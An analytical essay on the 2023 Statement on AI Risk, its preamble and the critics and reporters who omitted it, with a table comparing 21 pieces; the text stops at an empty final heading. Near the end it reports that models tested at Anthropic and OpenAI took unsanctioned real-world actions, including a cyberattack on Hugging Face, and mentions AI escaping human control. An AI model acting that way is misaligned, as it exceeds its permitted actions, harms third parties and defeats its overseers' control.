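# The preamble to the 2023 AI extinction statement and the critics who left it out

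## What the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023

The Statement on AI Risk is a 22-word sentence that calls for treating the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on its website on 30 May 2023 with the names of several hundred scientists, executives and public figures who had signed it. Just above the statement, the Center printed a four-sentence preamble that discusses AI's risks in general before turning to the most severe ones.

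The preamble matters because of a dispute that began at once. Critics held that warnings about extinction slight present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems already do through biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance or exploited labour. Some critics charge the statement with dismissal, saying that it denies or belittles these harms, which a reader can check against the text. Others charge it with distraction, saying that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from them. This second charge is a claim about effects, and it could be true even if the statement doesn't belittle present harms. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported a version of it in his story on the release. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was by then already answering such complaints, partly by quoting the preamble.

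The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." It does not describe how AI might kill everyone, propose a remedy, or mention present harms.

The list begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic come next. They are the chief executives of three of the companies building the most capable AI systems. The third Turing Award winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times report, counted more than 350 signatories on the first day, and TIME later put the number of prominent academics and industry leaders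 above 500. Philosophers, physicists and the musician Grimes also signed. Hendrycks had founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing his doctorate, and TIME put its staff at a little more than a dozen.

### The preamble, sentence by sentence

The Center began by saying that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public are increasingly discussing "a broad spectrum of important ...". It chose the words "important" and "urgent" itself, so it was not only reporting other people's worries. It gave no examples, and the phrase is broad enough to cover biased hiring software, cyberattacks and extinction. The Center did not say that any of these risks had already caused harm, though "urgent" suggests it.

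In the second sentence, the Center wrote that "even so", people can find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks". It was contrasting how freely people discuss different risks, and did not write that the easily discussed ones matter less. But it did rank the hard-to-voice risks among the "most severe", and anyone who thinks that present harms are the worst thing about AI could already object to that. The word "extinction" does not appear in the preamble.

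According to the third sentence, the "succinct statement below" has two purposes, the first of which is to overcome the obstacle and "open up discussion". The obstacle was partly social. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge who helped bring about the statement, told O'Brien that people used to mock him for worrying about existential risk from AI. He said some scientists kept quiet because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

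In the fourth sentence, the Center said it also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take such risks seriously. The phrase fits well in its game theory sense, in which a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who suspects that her colleagues share her worry may still keep quiet because she cannot tell whether they know about each other. A public list of names removes that doubt for everyone who reads it. Hendrycks described this situation to Roose, saying that even people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers", although many others had concerns they would express only in private.

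The preamble is 78 words long, about three and a half times the length of the sentence it introduces. The first 20 words are an acknowledgement of a wider range of risks, and the other 58 concern the most severe risks and the purpose of the statement.

*Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), published the same day by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), describes the preamble as "more than twice as long as the main event" and quotes nearly all of it. The quotation differs from the Center's current page only in the second sentence, where DW has "AI's most severe risks" and the page has "advanced AI's most severe risks". Both include "advanced" in the fourth sentence. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, paraphrased the page and also left the word out the first time but kept it the second.

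An early edit by the Center would explain the match, and the timing allows for one. Fung (2023), in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk*, first reported the release for CNN at 13:33 UTC. The earliest dated copy with "advanced" in the second sentence is a note that Mendes (2023), in *AI experts, journalists, policymakers, and the public are increasingly…*, posted more than three hours later, at 16:51 UTC. The Wayback Machine captured the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* the next afternoon with the word in both places, and the March 2026 copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Statement on AI Risk* entry has the same text. Without a copy from the first hours, an edit remains a guess, and the two outlets may have dropped "advanced" themselves.

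The word "advanced" makes little difference. It ties the risks that are hard to voice to systems more powerful than those of 2023; without it, the second sentence could also cover severe harm from existing systems. The opening acknowledgement appears in both DW's version and the later copies.

### The press release and Hendrycks's thread

The Center acknowledged present harms in two other places that day, and more plainly in both than in the preamble.

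One was the press release, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its headline put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". This is a stronger claim than the one-sentence statement, in which the signatories ask for priority alongside nuclear war but don't say how large the risk is. The first four paragraphs cover the leading signatories, the statement, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future, and a comparison with the early debates over atomic energy. In the fifth, the Center called it crucial to address the negative impacts of AI "already being felt across the world", then turned immediately to the need for foresight about more advanced systems. In the same paragraph, Hendrycks listed "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks before asking industry and governments to confront the threat to human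 existence as well.

The release's phrase "already being felt" rules out the idea that all the risks lie ahead, which the preamble leaves open. But the release did not include the preamble. A reporter working from the release would have had the statement's single sentence and the remark about negative impacts, but would have seen the words "important and urgent risks" only by following the link to the statement at the foot of the page. Some outlets did have the release. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted its line about "a historic coalition of AI experts", which is not on the statement's own page.

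Hendrycks also posted a Twitter thread with examples, which the Center had left out, of the preamble's "important and urgent risks from AI". He listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization, and wrote that all of these were such risks, "not just the risk of extinction". Bias and misinformation are central to the case made by critics of present harms. The other three are things people do with AI on purpose, and these critics also tend to have concerns that he didn't list, such as exploited labour.

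Fung quoted the best-known part of the thread, in which Hendrycks wrote that a society can deal with more than one risk at a time: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He added that it would be "reckless to exclusively prioritize present harms" and also reckless to ignore them. Hendrycks, who ran the campaign, was directly denying the charge of dismissing present harms. The thread contains no evidence on whether societies do manage several risks at once when attention and money are short.

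Hendrycks made the same point to O'Brien, saying that society could deal with the "urgent, ongoing harms" of systems that generate text and images while also starting on "potential catastrophes around the corner". He did not make it in the remarks Vincent quoted in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for the Australian broadcaster ABC. There he explained the statement by saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", referring to human extinction. Soon after the release, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that governing AI well would mean "addressing a range of different problems". The Center repeated the acknowledgement in varying words, so it was not a slip or an afterthought on one web page.

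### Why the signed text was one sentence

Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a much longer open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading AI companies. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause and did not sign.

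The new statement included no proposal that specific. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but disagreed about particular risks or how to prevent them. A "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, "dilutes the message". The approach succeeded at least in attracting signatures, including those of Altman, Hassabis, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.

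Fung reported that Krueger first proposed the statement, and the Center credits him with suggesting one sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. Krueger told O'Brien that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and thought that things could go badly in many ways. He singled out extinction, specifically through AI systems that escape human control, as historically the most controversial of them. On that account, the sentence covers extinction because people found that subject the hardest to raise, which is also the preamble's reasoning.

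This explains why the statement omits remedies better than it explains why it omits present harms. Experts who disagree about a licensing scheme will not sign a text that demands one, but it is harder to imagine Hinton or Altman refusing to sign because of half a clause on bias and misinformation. Perhaps any such clause would have started an argument over which risk should come first. The Center put its acknowledgement in the preamble and the press release, which did not need the signatories' agreement.

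### What the signatories endorsed

The Center's wording suggests that people signed only the sentence, which would make the acknowledgement the Center's own. In its press release, the Center says the signatories signed "a single-sentence statement", and in the preamble it refers to the "statement below" as something separate. The preamble's fourth sentence also describes the signatories in the third person, as a growing number of people whose views the Center wants to make known.

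It is less clear whether the signatories saw the preamble before they signed. A 2024 print of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has a signing form on the same page as the preamble and the sentence, with fields for name, title, affiliation and work email, and a promise of a verification message. Anyone who signed that way could have read the preamble first. The earliest signatories received the statement differently. According to Roose, it went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and then to several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Neither Roose nor the Center recorded whether those first readers received the sentence alone or a draft of the whole page, and no other account of the release settles this.

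Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement but had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, posted on 1 June, he wrote that he did not believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and he thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote, and he resolved to stay away from group statements in future. He also agreed with critics who wanted more weight on serious risks that are more urgent.

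Schneier reproduced only the sentence and discussed only its wording. That would fit with his having received nothing else, though he would probably have left out the preamble anyway when quoting what he had signed. His case is better evidence of how much people could disagree and still sign the same 22 words. Krueger's view is far from his. The title of an essay by Krueger (2026) describes the risk of extinction as "an overriding priority", which is much stronger than the "global priority" that both men had signed. Schneier's name was still on the list in the 2024 print. If two signatories could differ this much about the word "extinction", nobody can safely infer from the preamble what either of them, or Altman, or Hinton, thought about present harms. The preamble is good evidence of the Center's position, because the Center wrote it, but evidence of the signatories' views has to come from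 what they wrote under their own names, as Schneier did.

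## Which reports and critiques left the preamble out

If critics usually leave out the preamble, their readers don't learn that the Center acknowledged other risks before it turned to the most severe ones. No one appears to have published a count of how often critics omit it. The 21 pieces compared here, nearly all from 2023, came up in searches for the statement and are not a random sample. They can show whether omission is common and how it affected particular arguments, but not what share of all coverage left the preamble out.

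A writer can quote the preamble's phrase "open up discussion" but skip its opening sentence, which acknowledges a "broad spectrum" of risks. It is also possible to leave out the preamble and still report, from an interview or Hendrycks's Twitter thread, that the Center cared about other risks too.

### News reports

In the New York Times, Roose quoted the one-sentence statement but nothing from the preamble. He mentioned fears that AI would spread misinformation and eliminate white-collar jobs, but he attributed the worry about "biased and incorrect responses" to skeptics of extinction risk. A reader could easily think that present harms were the skeptics' concern rather than the signatories'.

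DW quoted nearly all of the preamble, and at least three other outlets printed its opening acknowledgement of other risks. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* ends with all four of the preamble's sentences. 9to5Mac's *AI could make humans extinct, say top experts and CEOs* also quotes all four, but its writer summarized them beforehand as saying that the statement should open discussion and that more and more experts think "the stakes could be this high", so readers who skipped the quotation would have missed the other risks. WRAL TechWire printed the preamble under the heading "The Statement", so readers might think that Hinton and Altman had signed the acknowledgement as well.

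Other reporters used the preamble only to explain what the statement was for. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) uses two phrases from it, about voicing concerns and opening up discussion, but neither comes from the first sentence. The reporter did note later that the Center divides AI risks into eight categories, and gave personalized disinformation as one example. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, a news report for Fortune, named the preamble and quoted "open up discussion", then wrote that the discussion was about preparing for AI's "potentially world-ending capabilities". That is a fair reading of the preamble's later sentences, but it omits the first.

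The paraphrase in USA Today's *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* is stranger because it presents the preamble's concession as the statement's purpose. According to the newspaper, the Center released the statement to encourage experts, journalists, policymakers and the public to talk more about urgent risks from AI. According to the preamble, those groups are already talking about urgent risks, and the Center wants to make room for the ones they find hard to raise.

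MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), a report from the American public radio network NPR, omits the preamble entirely. But it includes Hendrycks's "yes/and" remark and the list of urgent risks from his thread, so its readers learned more about present harms than DW's readers did.

### Critics who left it out

The omission mattered most in a Fortune newsletter published less than two and a half hours after Bove's report. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) wrote that the 22 words were "not a sample quote but the whole thing". He objected that they drew attention toward long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. He worried that AI would damage society as insidiously as social media had, and wrote that "this statement doesn't even go there".

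That is true of the statement's one sentence. The preamble doesn't name Meyer's worry either, but "a broad spectrum" could include it, and he could hardly have made the point so flatly if he had quoted those words. His complaint about attention would still have stood. Meyer also mentioned the Center for AI Safety's press release, so he seems to have had its plainer acknowledgement available, but he didn't use it either.

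The preamble might also have helped the professor of AI who wrote Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, an essay first published by The Conversation. The professor complained that the signatories had described no specific route to extinction, and looked for one in the list of eight risk categories elsewhere on the Center's website. Apart from weaponization, the professor found it unclear how these "still awful" risks could kill everyone. But the Center need not have meant all eight as routes to extinction. The preamble distinguishes a broad range of risks from the most severe ones, and a reader who noticed this might have taken manipulated news or oppressive regimes as serious problems in their own right. The professor's request for a specific scenario would remain, since the preamble has none.

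Other critiques left out the preamble but included a different acknowledgement that served the same purpose. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes the statement's single sentence without the preamble. The article's main critic of the statement is Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development. Baker called the statement "self-serving hype" that distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", including exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. The reporter, Andrew Paul, then included Hendrycks's remark that ignoring present harms would be reckless. This remark answers Baker more directly than anything in the preamble, so adding the preamble would have changed very little.

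In their Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also quoted the one-sentence statement without its preamble. They argued that one species has driven another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that the AI of 2023 could do none of these on its own because it depended on people for power, chips and repairs. Fully automating the economy would take a long time, they added, giving people many chances to intervene. They granted that those who want priority for extinction "are also calling for other more immediate AI risks to be a priority", which already covered everything the preamble's first sentence could have told them. They still objected to giving extinction priority because institutions have finite attention.

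Wong (2023) interviewed Hendrycks, Bengio and several critics for *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an article in The Atlantic, and quoted the statement's single sentence without the preamble. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told him that the "sci-fi narrative" in the statement "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, thought that GPT-4 was only an incremental improvement on earlier models, with more data and parameters. Wong wrote that the two sides disagreed about "which harm is most concerning", not about whether AI was harmful, and acknowledging present harms doesn't resolve that disagreement. He also included an OpenAI spokesperson's assurance that the company had to mitigate "both current and longer-term risks", although he clearly gave it little weight.

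Some complaints were about the signatories' views, which the preamble doesn't cover. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), Rae Hodge quoted Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction, who predicted that "you'll never see these people signing a document like this" about the harms AI companies were already causing. Torres added that the signatories thought of such harms as "mere ripples". The preamble's words "important and urgent" are evidence that the Center didn't dismiss these harms, but Torres was talking about the signatories, who hadn't signed the preamble. A similar document about present harms, signed by the same people, would be a better rebuttal.

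David Moschella made nearly the opposite complaint in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, written for ITIF, a technology policy institute. He objected that the sentence had "no mention of AI's benefits". A footnote shows that he consulted the Center's page on 7 June, so he probably saw the preamble, which doesn't mention benefits either. He then listed twelve common fears, including bias, lost privacy and deepfakes, and argued that they might all prove largely manageable. He would presumably have seen the preamble's "important and urgent risks" as more of the alarmism he was criticizing.

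Alex Hanna, also of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender quoted even less of the statement. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they kept six words, "the risk of extinction from AI", and paraphrased the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. They described the signatories as "hundreds of industry leaders", which leaves out the many academics on the list. Their examples of existing dangers include wrongful arrests, surveillance, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They held that these, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", are the real threat of AI. They relied partly on the view, widespread among critics in 2023, that language models generate text without understanding it and cannot reason. The preamble's acknowledgment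 of other urgent risks concedes little to people who think extinction is a fantasy, and Hanna and Bender wanted regulators to stop attending to the risk of extinction altogether.

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quoted its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The Center agreed in the preamble that AI poses urgent risks, but it also aimed to get people talking about doomsday, which would not persuade an editor who wants them to stop.

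### Signatories and defenders

Writers on the other side also left the preamble out, sometimes when it would have helped them. The Center omitted it from its press release, and Schneier omitted it from his post. He also quoted from *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a critical essay by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that does mention the preamble.

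Price and Connelly, who have both held senior posts at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had more reason to use the preamble. They thought it absurd to assume that "we can't be worried about two things at the same time", and the preamble would have been evidence that the people warning of extinction did not assume this. They quoted neither the preamble nor the sentence it introduced, and pointed instead to a different Cambridge institute, which had worked on near-term and long-term risks together since 2016. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a defence for TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) acknowledged present harms themselves in the rest of the title: "But That Doesn't Mean We Shouldn't Talk About Present Harms Too".

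Defenders and the Center's own press office also left out the preamble, so a critic who did the same was not necessarily hiding anything. People had signed the sentence itself, which was short enough to print in full.

### The count

The table covers only pieces that quote or retell the statement, so it leaves out Price and Connelly. It should also list two more critiques. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* includes the full preamble, while law professor Ryan Calo's essay for Undark includes only the statement itself.

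A piece counts as quoting the preamble if it reproduces at least three consecutive words as a quotation. It counts as passing on the acknowledgement if a reader would learn from its quotation or paraphrase of the preamble that AI poses a wider range of risks. The last column records any similar acknowledgement from the Center, a signatory or others who share their concern. A dash there means the writer had already used the preamble's own acknowledgement. "First week" marks undated pieces whose wording places them within days of the release.

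| Piece | Date | Kind | Quotes the preamble | Passes on its acknowledgement | Acknowledgement from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times | 30 May 2023 | News | No | No | No |
| DW | 30 May 2023 | News | Nearly all | Yes | – |
| Los Angeles Times | 30 May 2023 | News | Two phrases | No | In part, from the Center's list of risks |
| Bove, Fortune | 30 May 2023 | News | One phrase | No | No |
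| MPR News | 30 May 2023 | News | No | No | Yes, from Hendrycks |
| Engadget | First week | News | All | Yes | – |
| 9to5Mac | First week | News | All | Yes | – |
| WRAL TechWire | First week | News | Yes | Yes | – |
| USA Today | First week | News | Paraphrase | Distorted | – |
| Meyer, Fortune | 30 May 2023 | Criticism | No | No | No |
| *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* | 31 May 2023 | Criticism | Paraphrase | Yes | – |
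| Salon | 31 May 2023 | Criticism | No | No | No |
| PC Gamer | First week | Criticism | All | Yes | – |
| Popular Science | First week | Criticism | No | No | Yes, from Hendrycks |
| Freethink | First week | Criticism | No | No | In part, from the Center's list of risks |
| Wong, The Atlantic | 2 June 2023 | Criticism | No | No | Yes, from OpenAI |
| ITIF | June 2023 | Criticism | No | No | Yes, from signatories' interviews |
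| Richards and colleagues, Noema | 2023 | Criticism | No | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Undark | 2023 | Criticism | No | No | No |
| Scientific American | February 2024 | Criticism | No | No | No |
| Schneier | 1 June 2023 | Signatory | No | No | Yes, his own view |

Nine of the eleven critical pieces in this sample include nothing from the preamble. Finding two or three more critics who quoted it would still leave most critics omitting it. By contrast, six of the nine news reports quote at least a phrase, though only four convey the acknowledgement intact.

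Five of the nine critical pieces that omitted the preamble still acknowledged, sometimes only slightly, that people behind the statement took other risks seriously. Moschella, for instance, remarked with surprise on how often signatories brought up student essays and deepfakes in interviews. Readers of the other four, Meyer, Salon, Undark and Scientific American, would not have learned of these other concerns.

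The dates are only weak evidence that critics forgot the preamble as time passed. Two of the eleven critical pieces use it, and both date from the first week. The four other early pieces leave it out, as do all five from 2 June onward. If the two pieces that use the preamble had fallen at random among the eleven, both would have been in the earliest six about 27 percent of the time. Moschella's footnote also suggests that at least one later critic had the page open.

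### Later retellings

By 2024, writers were mentioning the statement in passing, usually keeping the word "extinction" and the names of famous signatories. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) names Altman, Hinton and others who signed, then quotes the sentence, calling it a "chilling one-sentence statement".

Wong (2025) returned to the subject for The Atlantic in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. He quoted the same six words as Hanna and Bender and, like them, paraphrased the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 he had contrasted present harms with the talk of extinction, but now he wrote that the doomers' underlying concerns had become harder to dismiss, because chatbots seemed to be driving some people into psychotic episodes. The preamble's phrase "broad spectrum" would have suited this argument well, since it treated present and future dangers as related.

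The 2026 Dispatches essay *AI and Its Discontents* called the statement "sobering" and contrasted it with President Trump's approach to AI. The preamble has survived mainly on the Center for AI Safety's page, where it still appeared above the statement in January 2026.

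## Critics who quoted the preamble and still objected

Like PC Gamer, Vice printed the acknowledgement of other risks and then criticized the statement. Its *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* includes all 78 words of the preamble except "below". The writer later calls the statement "fear-mongering" and complains that it distracts from problems AI is already causing.

The Center could acknowledge present harms and still distract from them. But the writer never explains why the acknowledgement falls short, and instead turns to other people's objections.

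### Attention and motive

Most of those objections came from three researchers. Vice doesn't mention whether they had read the preamble.

Sasha Luccioni, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, thought it was misleading for the signed sentence to put existential risk from AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics". Those were already affecting millions of people, she argued, whereas the risk of AI destroying humanity was "very hypothetical". The sentence names pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change, and nuclear war fits her contrast badly because the weapons exist but a full-scale nuclear war has never happened. Apart from the comparison, she also objected that companies like OpenAI were drawing public attention away from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information they produce.

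Emily Bender called the statement "a media stunt" that would make the technology look more powerful than it was and draw attention away from harms such as biased systems, border surveillance and the theft of creative work. Hendrycks, however, had told O'Brien that "nobody is saying that GPT-4 or ChatGPT today" raised the concerns it described. That makes the statement a poor advertisement for the products then on sale, although a company might still benefit if people believed its next product could be dangerously powerful.

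Bender also suspected a motive. A week earlier, Altman had threatened that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of a draft law requiring summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. She found it unsurprising that companies in that position would want to "reframe the discussion". This is some evidence of Altman's motive, but little evidence of why the professors on the list signed. Vice went further and attributed the statement to "the exact same people who are financially benefiting" from AI. But O'Brien reported that experts in nuclear science, pandemics and climate change had signed too, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The Vice writer also thought the statement assumed that nobody could slow AI down, yet the same article describes Bengio as a top signatory of the letter calling for a pause.

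The preamble comes closest to answering Deborah Raji, who asked in a tweet that Vice quoted, "Is extinction status that necessary for something to be important?" The Center's answer was no, because the preamble called a broad spectrum of risks "important" without mentioning extinction. But extinction was the only AI risk named in the statement that famous people were asked to sign. Raji was also puzzled that people preferred a "saving the world" narrative to one about helping the next person, which the preamble doesn't address.

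### Two readings of "Even so"

The Center for AI Safety joined its acknowledgement to its complaint with the words "Even so", which can be read in two ways. They may be a sincere concession that the other risks are important and urgent and that people are right to discuss them, though some of the most severe risks still need help getting a hearing. Or they may draw a contrast, suggesting that attention to the other risks crowds out the severe ones. The second reading reverses the charge of distraction, because it has the Center implying that talk of other risks distracts from extinction.

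The ordinary meaning of "even so" favours reading it as a concession. Dictionary.com lists "nevertheless" and "still" as equivalents, which writers use when one fact would lead people to expect another and the expectation fails. Here, people would expect more talk about AI's risks to make any of them easier to raise, and the Center was saying that this hadn't happened for some of the worst. If it had meant that the other discussions caused the difficulty, "as a result" would have been the natural phrase.

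The word "also" in the last sentence is weak further evidence that the experts it describes take the broader range of AI risks seriously. The Center wrote that they "also take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", which could equally mean that they have joined others who already did.

On the other hand, a writer can use "even so" without caring about what comes before it. In one of the dictionary's examples, someone claimed that a dish contained no garlic, "but even so I could taste it". The speaker concedes only that the other person made the claim. The Center conceded more with the words "important and urgent", but the preamble's other three sentences are about the severe risks and the people worried about them.

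The best support for the contrast is that the preamble never explains why severe risks are hard to voice. The Center wrote that it wanted to overcome "this obstacle", but the only possible cause on the page is all the discussion of other risks, mentioned in the sentence before. The crowding-out reading is therefore a natural mistake, if it is a mistake. The wording fits the concession better, and so does what the organizers told reporters.

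### Was extinction still hard to talk about?

Hendrycks and Krueger both described the obstacle to speaking out as embarrassment. Krueger had been mocked, and Hendrycks told O'Brien that the organizers had to get people to "come out of the closet" because many were "silently speaking among each other". Roose reported that Hinton had quit Google that month so he could speak more freely about AI's potential harms. In these accounts, nobody kept quiet because other people were talking about bias.

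People were already discussing extinction from AI openly by the end of May 2023. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan called 2023 the year that extinction risk from AI "went mainstream". They cited leading publications, 10 Downing Street and a White House document on AI strategy as examples. Six days before the statement appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". All three executives then signed the statement. The Center's own press release cited a poll in which most Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, which fits poorly with the preamble's claim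 that such fears are hard to voice.

Both accounts can be true, because newspapers may cover a subject widely while a researcher still expects her colleagues to laugh at her for raising it. The Center wrote that voicing these concerns "can be difficult" but didn't specify for whom. It was probably much harder for a young academic than for an executive who had just discussed existential threats with a prime minister. By then, the executives whose names made the statement news may have needed the least help from it in voicing their concerns.

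Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch thought that executives had the opposite problem. In a passage quoted by Salon, she wrote that they were happy to band together to amplify talk of existential risk, but "much more reticent to get together to discuss harms" that their tools were already causing. The meeting with Sunak, which also had disinformation on the agenda, counts only slightly against her, because it was a conversation with a government and she was comparing what companies chose to say together in public. She also noticed that the statement didn't call for a pause in development, which would have affected OpenAI's business directly, and far more than signing a sentence about extinction did.

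### Why single out extinction?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan used the preamble to argue against the statement. Lazar is a philosopher, and Narayanan studies AI's effects on society. They wrote that global priorities should be "the most important, and urgent, problems that humanity faces". They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a future system wiping out humanity, but held that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They asked why the focus should be on extinction when, according to the preamble itself, AI poses "other serious societal-scale risks".

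They then compared how pressing the dangers were. In May 2023 the COVID-19 pandemic was continuing, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. If the signatories thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. If not, runaway AI was "a way off yet" and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. The three believed most signatories held this second view. They concluded that society should put more weight on harms already happening or close at hand, including growing inequality and the loss of freedom to power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies.

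The preamble contained a better premise for these critics than the one they took from it. They seem to have borrowed "societal-scale" from the signed sentence, where it describes pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the Center described the broad spectrum of AI risks as "important and urgent", the same two qualities the critics required of a global priority. It called the risks that are hard to voice "severe" but not urgent. By the critics' definition, then, the Center had given the other risks a good claim to be global priorities while asking people to sign a sentence about extinction. The Center could answer that the broad spectrum includes extinction, or that its sentence leaves room for other priorities. Even so, this objection is harder to dismiss than the observation that AI poses other serious risks.

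Their definition is also flawed, because they judged urgency mostly by how soon the harm would arrive. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". A government that waits for a pandemic to start before making pandemics a priority has waited too long. Urgency also depends on how long prevention takes. If dangerous AI were 25 years away and learning to control it took 20, the work would have to start within five years.

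Lazar and his colleagues replied that people can act on existing risks now and that doing so prepares them for later ones. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, a short summary from Lazar's research group, goes further and presents work on better-understood risks from concrete systems as the best way to avoid existential risk. If that were right, the two sides would have little left to argue about, since the same work would serve both. But experience with biased hiring software would have to carry over to a system that resists human control, and the essay by Lazar and his colleagues gives no evidence that it does. Some of that experience might, such as practice in auditing companies or writing rules that they can't evade.

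The choice they offered the signatories is weaker, because people can believe that a danger is close and still keep building. If one company stops, a less careful rival may take its place, so a worried executive might carry on while asking for rules that bind everyone. There is now good evidence that people reason this way. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and had not resigned, put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". His colleague Samuel Marks explained that companies keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The commercial pressure supports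 the suspicion in the fast.ai essay that people who profit from bringing fire make poor firefighters.

None of this shows what most signatories believed in 2023, and Lazar, Howard and Narayanan offered no survey of them. Hendrycks did compare the warning to those of nuclear scientists in the 1930s, before the bomb existed. Chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, so by that comparison "a way off yet" could mean less than seven years. Loss of control has also become less hypothetical since 2023. Nolan reported that models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face. These actions fall far short of extinction, but the essay had treated this kind of behaviour as something that would require an unforeseeable advance.

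People who defend the statement can also deny that other AI risks are as important. A society can recover from inequality or a bad government, at least in principle, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone who would have been born later. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan addressed the severity of extinction only with the phrase "bad as it would be."

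That calculation depends on the 1 percent, which is what the two sides disagree about. Luccioni called the risk "very hypothetical", and the severity of extinction doesn't make it more likely. The distinction between terminal and recoverable harms is also not clear-cut. A person killed by a faulty system can't be brought back, and a government with good enough surveillance might stay in power for generations. The fast.ai essay's concerns about AI and concentrated power are partly about harms that would be very hard to undo.

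Lazar and his colleagues also argued that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably be able to do much earlier. They took "extinction from AI" to imply an autonomous system, which is also what Krueger singled out. But the signed sentence doesn't specify how extinction would happen, and Hendrycks had included malicious use among the urgent risks in his thread, so their argument fits the statement better than they supposed. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, most signatories would surely count that as extinction from AI. If a person could do this before a rogue AI could, that is a reason to worry about extinction sooner.

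## Does the preamble answer the critics?

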